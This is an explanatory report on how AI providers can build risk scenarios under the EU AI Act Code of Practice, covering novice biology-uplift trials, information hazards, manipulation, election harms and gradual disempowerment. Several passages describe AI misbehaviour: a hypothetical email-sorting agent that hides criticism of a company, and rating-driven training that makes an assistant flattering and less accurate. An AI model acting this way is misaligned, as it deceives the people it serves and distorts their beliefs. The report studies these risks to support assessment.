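According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. One of Anthropic's two threat models covers people with basic technical training, and the other covers a well-resourced team without a top specialist. A state with its own specialists might use a model mainly to save time, and a test of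 novices would not measure the time saved.

The scale of the attack also varies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes counting "uplift" (extra help beyond what people could get without the model) as material only if researchers detect it in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. A shared minimum makes studies easier to compare, but an attack that injures 100 people and one that starts a pandemic would both meet it, and they may require very different skills.

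### What happened when novices used AI models?

By early 2025, a leading OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers then set out to learn whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work, and METR (2026) published an account by one of them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting trial, which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had only the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards turned off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that represented steps in making a virus. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

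In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues instead tested 57 novices on computer-based problems, giving them up to 13 hours for some.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Computer |
| Measure | Finished all three core tasks | Accuracy across eight sets of problems |
| Internet only | 6.6% (5 of 76) | About 5% |
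| With AI models | 5.2% (4 of 77) | Over 17% |
| Main weakness | Too few people succeeded to detect a moderate effect | Participants knew which group they were in, and some answers were online |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the group with AI was about three and a half times as accurate as the group without it. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it.

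The laboratory result offers limited reassurance because, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further on most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

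Forecasters had expected a larger difference. The companion study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people beforehand, including biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. They predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. A provider that had used these forecasts in its risk model would have overestimated both how often novices succeed and how much 2025 models helped them.

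A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 made planning choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore seems to explain part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, so the whole group might not have reached 41% even with better advice.

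*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience as a security strategy. If a provider's scenario has the attacker fail because they lack practical skill, it needs a new test for each major model, because the trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025.

### What a novice study can and cannot tell a provider

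A novice study measures what a model and an inexperienced user achieve together. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. Such a study is useful evidence about a novice but would understate the danger from someone skilled with AI, which is why the Code has evaluators match the abilities of the attacker in the scenario.

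The number of potential attackers matters too. The figures below are invented.

| Attackers | Number | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| Trained scientists | 20 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 |

AI triples the novices' chances and only doubles the scientists', yet it adds the same number of expected attacks from each group. A provider that reported only the ratios would make the novices look like the greater concern. If the scientists were capable of a much deadlier attack, they would account for more of the added harm.

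### When the scenario itself is dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three kinds of hazard in his 2011 typology apply to scenarios. Detailed instructions are a data hazard. A general idea that an attacker had not considered is an idea hazard. Drawing attention to a known idea is an attention hazard, because attackers learn which of many possibilities experts fear most.

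A provider's scenario can do harm even without instructions if it draws attention to a weakness that attackers had overlooked. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make.

Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem in their own paper, since reporting that AI helps novices could encourage some of them to try. They decided to publish overall results, so that governments could respond, and left out operational details. The usual answer is graded disclosure, in which people see as much as they need for their role. A provider could divide a biological scenario as follows:

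| Audience | What it sees |
|---|---|
| The public | The attacker's training and resources, the scale of harm, the overall test results and the provider's conclusion |
| The AI Office and vetted outside experts | The test tasks, the detailed results and the kinds of step where the model helped |
| A few specialists with security clearance | The full sequence of steps, and any weakness that the provider has not yet fixed |

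Leaving details out of a published scenario may offer less protection as AI improves. The UK government's AI Security Institute has begun to measure whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from partial descriptions (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). If they can, agents may also be able to fill in the details missing from a scenario, so a provider should test for this before releasing a public version.

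Too much secrecy also makes review less reliable, as the dispute over the 2006 assessment showed. The National Research Council's committee first called the method adequate but incomplete. It later advised against using the assessment, and said it had changed its mind after receiving the full report. DHS replied that key members had received copies months before the first verdict. Whichever account is right, reviewers who see only a summary of a provider's scenarios may approve scenarios they would reject if they read the full version.

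## How can scenarios be built for gradual harms to society?

To build a scenario for a gradual harm, a provider can start with the institution that would suffer, such as an election, and work backwards to what would have to go wrong. It then needs an estimate of what would happen without its model, and a few measurements that would show the harm developing. A provider can do this for its own model's contribution, but not for the combined effect of every company's models. Harmful manipulation is the only one of these risks that the Code requires providers to assess, and lawmakers and drafters have disagreed about the rest.

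### Why the usual form does not fit

The hospital attack has criminals and victims, and it happens on a single night. Suppose instead that millions of people gradually stop reading local news because an AI assistant answers their questions. Nobody intends harm, and every answer may be accurate. Social media and falling advertising revenue also contribute. The damage, such as town councils that no reporter covers, is visible only in national figures.

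*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why safety work tends to neglect gradual harms. These harms are less vivid than a catastrophe. Their causes are hard to separate, since chatbot use may cause loneliness or result from it. And they are hard to measure, because somebody must first choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. The paper cites a four-week trial in which neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on users. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial could not show whether heavy use was the cause.

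A low rate of harm can also mean a large number of cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort beliefs. On a service with 50 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 25,000 such conversations. The researchers measured potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Privacy rules also limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow a person over months.

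Safeguards are another difficulty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a pathway in which AI displaces human workers. The pathway starts with a capable model, which most people want. The paper therefore places most of the risk management later, in how society uses AI and meets people's needs, where a provider has little control.

### What the Code requires for societal risks

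Appendix 1.1 of the Code lists most societal risks, such as those to democratic processes, as examples, so a provider needs scenarios for them only if they meet the legal definition of systemic risk. The hardest requirement to meet is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker chatbots also gave people wrong information about voting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" more broadly than the AI Act does, for any risk that arises from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A risk can therefore be systemic in the report's sense but not under the Act.

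Harmful manipulation is always on a provider's list of risks, but the Code defines it as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which suggests that someone, or perhaps the model, is pursuing an aim. An assistant that misleads voters because its information is out of date fits better under risks to democratic processes, which a provider may leave off its list if it has good reasons.

Measure 4.1 allows providers to use other acceptance criteria for risks outside the four specified ones if capability tiers are unsuitable. This helps with gradual harms because no test of a model's abilities can show when a society relies on it too much. A provider could instead limit the share of adults who use its assistant as their main source of election news.

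### The dispute over these risks

In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, wrote to Henna Virkkunen about the draft Code. They objected that it let providers choose whether to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine only whether its provider has duties on systemic risk under the Act. They argued that a provider with these duties must assess every systemic risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, whether or not the risk comes from an advanced capability.

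The final text moved towards their position by requiring signatories to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1. Some civil society groups still considered it too vague. In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy calls for a separate category for civic discourse and elections, with concrete threats such as forged election records and voice calls that discourage people from voting. It also says the Code mentions democracy-related risks only under harmful manipulation, but Appendix 1.1 refers to democratic processes too.

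The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wanted a narrower focus. In their statement, on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say the core of the legal definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". There are also practical arguments for a narrower focus. The AI Office has few staff, other EU laws already cover discrimination, privacy and online platforms, and a long list of vaguely assessed risks could draw attention away from biological weapons.

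Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, reply that large-scale manipulation or discrimination can cause widespread disruption whichever model it comes from. They think the Act's definition is too narrow. That is a good argument for changing the law, but it implies that the present wording supports the chairs' position.

The lawmakers' reading gives the words "specific to" very little effect, and the narrowest reading would do the same to half the examples in Appendix 1.1. A provider should therefore examine each example and record its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. New capabilities can also bring an old harm within the definition. A weak chatbot could get a polling date wrong, but an assistant that remembers a voter's worries for a year and adapts its arguments to them may be a different kind of risk.

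### Sorting manipulation scenarios by where people meet them

Signatories discussed manipulation scenarios with the Commission on 27 March 2026, at the third meeting of their taskforce. According to CADE's summary, the Commission called scenarios "central for the risk assessment" and said evaluation settings should reflect them. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, proposed sorting the scenarios by the context in which people encounter the model's output. The examples in the table are invented.

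| Context | Example | What a test needs | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A voter asks the provider's assistant about politics every week | Long conversations in the real product, with memory on | The conversations |
| Third-party application | A budgeting app tells the model to favour one bank's loans | The app's own instructions | The requests, but not always what the user sees |
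| Agent | An agent that sorts a minister's email hides criticism of one company | Email access and weeks of simulated work | The agent's actions, if the provider runs it |
| Disseminated content | A campaign posts 100,000 comments written by the model | Readers who never use the model themselves | The writing, but not the readers |

This scheme makes gaps easy to find. Google DeepMind (2026) says its capability threshold for harmful manipulation covers "direct human-AI interactions", which fits the chatbot row best. Anthropic's two published scenarios describe social media campaigns, so they belong in the last row. A provider that used only one of these approaches would leave much of the table uncovered.

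The setting can also change the result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between automated tests run through a developer interface and tests in the chat product that ordinary people use. Two conversations with almost the same overall level of a harmful behaviour could also develop very differently from turn to turn. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, scored 13,590 cases across six models and six settings because most earlier benchmarks had used only one setting.

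The provider also has to decide what counts as harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google study, separates process harm, where manipulation bypasses a person's own reasoning, from outcome harm, where the person ends up worse off. According to the study, the Code defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but before release, evaluators can reliably measure only the model's behaviour. In Google's experiments with people, models that used manipulative tactics more often were not consistently more successful. A scenario should therefore specify both the behaviour and its effect, and a provider that has tested only the behaviour should say so.

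### What has followed since the meeting

In August 2026 Transluce published a much larger study, on mental health. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours in dozens of models. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which made the simulated users more realistic. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most still helped with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026 and may adapt them to study manipulation and political persuasion.

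Mental health is easier to study than democracy because researchers can start with people who have already come to harm. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built the DelusionEval test from real chat transcripts of such people. A team at MIT turned 18 publicly reported cases into more than 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis*. Both methods start from known harms, so they may miss harms that nobody has reported yet.

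The AI Office is also paying contractors to build scenarios. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice for technical assistance, has separate lots for harmful manipulation and for "sociotechnical risks". In both, contractors are to hold workshops with the office and produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the sociotechnical lot, and its work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026). The nonprofit FAR.AI will attack models in tests for the manipulation lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). No scenarios from either lot appear to be public yet. The project shows that the office considers risks beyond the four specified ones worth modelling.

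### A worked example: one assistant and many voters

In an invented example, 3 million of a country's 10 million voters use the same AI assistant to learn about a national election.

The provider starts with the institution, in this case an election, and asks what it needs in order to work. Voters must be able to find out how to vote and what the parties propose, and somebody must notice and correct serious errors. The provider then describes a failure in which many voters make their choice using AI answers that lean the same way, and nobody notices until after the election.

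The scenario can be built backwards from the harm, which requires four conditions: many voters rely on the assistant, its errors lean the same way, voters act on those errors, and the usual corrections fail. Each condition has several possible causes. The errors might lean one way because the model's training data ended before a new party existed, or because of "LLM grooming", in which outsiders covertly manipulate what chatbots say, for example by polluting their training data. In April 2026, an EU official urged AI companies to cooperate on detecting grooming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*). One scenario can cover both causes if the same test would catch them, but grooming involves an attacker and probably needs extra safeguards.

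**Providers should ask the people affected.** Measure 3.1 of the Code suggests surveys, community consultations and other participatory methods. Here the provider could consult election officials, local journalists, small parties and voters who speak minority languages. A new party, for example, would quickly notice if the assistant left it out. These groups should help choose the measurements, not just comment on a finished scenario. The European Partnership for Democracy complains that civil society made up only 11% of participants in drafting the Code, and that short deadlines made it hard to contribute.

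**Scenario builders can draw the feedback loops.** A reinforcing loop makes a change grow. As more voters use the assistant, fewer visit news sites, the sites cut reporters, and voters have fewer alternatives to the assistant. User ratings may create another reinforcing loop. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A provider that trains on such ratings could make its assistant more agreeable and less accurate.

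A correcting loop slows the change. Journalists may test the assistant and publish its mistakes, which leads some users to check its answers and the provider to fix the mistakes. Suppose the reinforcing loops add 10% a year to the number of misled voters, while corrections remove 8%. The number grows by 2% a year and takes 35 years to double. If newsroom cuts halve the corrections, it grows by 6% a year and doubles in 12 years. The provider should therefore monitor the corrections as closely as it monitors the assistant.

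**A scenario needs a defined baseline**, because people also found wrong information before AI assistants existed. The table compares the 3 million voters with an otherwise identical group who use ordinary web searches.

| | Web search | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters whose choice changes because of an error | 90,000 (3%) | 60,000 (2%) |
| Of these, moved towards Party A | 46,000 | 50,000 |
| Moved towards Party B | 44,000 | 10,000 |
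| Net movement towards Party A | 2,000 | 40,000 |

The assistant misleads a third fewer people than the websites do, but its net effect on the election is 20 times as large, because errors from many websites mostly cancel out. A provider that compared only error rates would wrongly conclude that its model had made the election safer.

Real figures would be much harder to get. The provider could randomly assign volunteers to use the assistant, web search or neither for a few weeks before an election, then test what they know and ask how they plan to vote. Simulated voters can help designers find biased answers, but Li and colleagues point out that claims about effects on people need evidence from real people.

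**Choose indicators and thresholds.** The provider should fix these before the election, along with its response.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Starting value | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who rely mainly on this assistant for election information | Independent survey every three months | 8% | 25% | Assess the risk again, and show links to several sources |
| Serious errors in answers about parties and voting | Election experts check 10,000 answers | 1% | 2% | Send questions about voting rules to the official election site |
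| Errors that favour the same party | The same 10,000 answers | 50% | 70% | Find the cause, and tell the election authority |
| Users who check another source | Survey of volunteers | 60% | 40% | Change how the assistant presents its answers |
| Time to correct an error that someone reports | The provider's records | 2 days | 5 days | Add staff before the vote |

More answers make it easier to distinguish bias from chance. With 1,000 answers and a 1% error rate, the experts would find about ten errors. In a two-party race, at least seven of the ten would favour the same party about a third of the time even if the assistant had no bias. With 10,000 answers, they would find about 100 errors, and a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

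If reliance, one-sided errors and the share of users who never check rise together, the scenario is probably unfolding, and the provider should act before anyone can measure the effect on votes. Passing one threshold does not prove that the election has been harmed.

Providers also need to test their response. Li and colleagues cite research in which showing people opposing views on social media increased political polarisation, so an assistant that always adds the other side's case could worsen polarisation. Monitoring is also risky, because political opinions are specially protected data under EU law. Providers can use surveys, volunteers and test questions to avoid tracking what each user believes. If they want usage data, they can use aggregate patterns. According to CADE Project, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that analysing how people use models after release can support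 risk assessment.

### Experience with large online platforms

The EU already requires something similar under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year. The law names four categories of risk: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Independent auditors check compliance, and the platforms publish the results.

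Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, but their review of earlier research lists serious weaknesses. The DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, so platforms and regulators negotiate the term's meaning. It is often unclear whether an assessment should cover the whole platform or one part, such as the system that recommends videos. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can model the same risk in incompatible ways, and there is no agreed method for choosing between their models.

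When platforms published their first assessments in late 2024, civil society groups complained that many focused on what users post and covered too little of the platforms' own design. The groups also found few figures for judging whether safeguards worked. Audits only partly solve this, because a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor may therefore confirm that a platform met its own standard without showing that the standard was right. The indicators in the voter example would be open to the same criticism if the provider alone chose them.

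Romania's presidential election in late 2024 shows how hard it can be to measure the effect of election interference. The general danger was already well known, since the Commission had run an exercise with platforms in April 2024 based on fictional scenarios of such interference. The constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate, and the Commission then opened an investigation into how TikTok had assessed and reduced risks to elections. Even in a case serious enough to annul the round, it is hard to determine how many votes the campaign changed.

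Regulators can sometimes act without proving harm. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed before the launch whether the rewards could be addictive. By August the company had agreed to withdraw them permanently from the EU, without anyone having to show that a particular user had become addicted. For gradual harms, a missing or weak assessment may be much easier to prove than the harm itself.

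### What research on gradual disempowerment adds

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the paper on the DSA, proposed a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small harms from AI slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) quotes this proposal but argues that people could lose influence without any collapse. The economy, culture and government would depend less on people as AI replaces human workers, creators and officials, so they would have less reason to serve people.

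This work shows a weakness in starting from a single institution, because a provider that writes separate scenarios for elections and employment may miss the links between them. For example, if AI puts local reporters out of work, the job losses in the employment scenario weaken a correcting loop in the election scenario. The provider can look for such links by listing the safeguards in each scenario and checking whether another scenario would remove them.

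Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for including only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also resist through protests, politics and personal refusal, which can stop or redirect a trend. This is a good reason to include correcting feedback loops in every scenario, though resistance may not prevent harm, because it can arrive too late or cause damage of its own. Jedlička himself expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause major disruption.

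Another test is whether people could still change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that humans could permanently lose their agency without an acute catastrophe, but that anyone who predicts such a loss must explain how people would permanently lose their options for recovery. A provider can turn this into an indicator. For example, a benefits office that uses the model could process claims without it for one day each year. If that takes twice as many staff as the year before, the office is losing its ability to work without the model, even if all the model's decisions are correct.

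### Can one provider assess a harm caused by many?

Providers can object that none of them can control or even observe a harm that many companies contribute to. Suppose experts agree that elections are at risk once 25% of adults rely on AI assistants whose errors lean the same way. Five such assistants each have 8% of adults as users, for a total of 40%. If one company withdrew its assistant, the total would still be 32%, even if none of its users switched to a rival, so each company could truthfully say that leaving the market would not solve the problem.

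This is a serious objection to asking one provider to estimate the total harm, but it is less convincing against the duty in the Code, which covers systemic risks "stemming from the model". A provider can still measure and change how many people rely on its own assistant, how often it is wrong and which way its errors lean. If all five companies corrected the bias in their own assistants, the risk would fall sharply even with the same number of users.

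Some of the missing information can also be collected without the companies' help. A university or the AI Office could ask all five assistants the same 10,000 questions to find out whether they make the same mistakes. Hacker and colleagues treat such correlated failures as a separate level of systemic risk, which can arise when models share similar training data or designs. Only the user figures would need to come from surveys or the companies. The AI Office could then compare the total across all five assistants with a common limit, much as financial supervisors look at risks across all banks as well as inside each one. Testing each assistant separately would miss small errors that favour the same party in all five.

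Another objection is that studies of long-term use take time and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the amount of evidence should depend on the product's role. A translation tool would need little evidence, while an assistant that gives personal advice for years would need much more. The provider could also test reversible safeguards while the studies continue, for example by switching off memory for political questions during an election campaign.
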